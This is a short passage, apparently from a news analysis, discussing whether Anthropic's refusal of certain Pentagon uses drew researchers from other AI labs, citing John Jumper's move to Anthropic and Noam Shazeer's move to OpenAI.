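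Anthropic's refusal may have made it more attractive to researchers at other labs, since hundreds of them publicly supported its position. There is very little evidence that any of them moved for that reason. Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for work on protein structures, left for Anthropic, but Shazeer had left for OpenAI the day before, according to The Executive Brief's *John Jumper exits Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon terms that Anthropic refused. Anthropic could also offer recruits shares that were rising fast in value.

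Anthropic refused only two uses, so it would not suit people who oppose all military work. It would appeal most to researchers like Turner, who want firm limits. If many of them moved there, the field would not lose them, but the labs that still supply the Pentagon would have fewer employees who might object.
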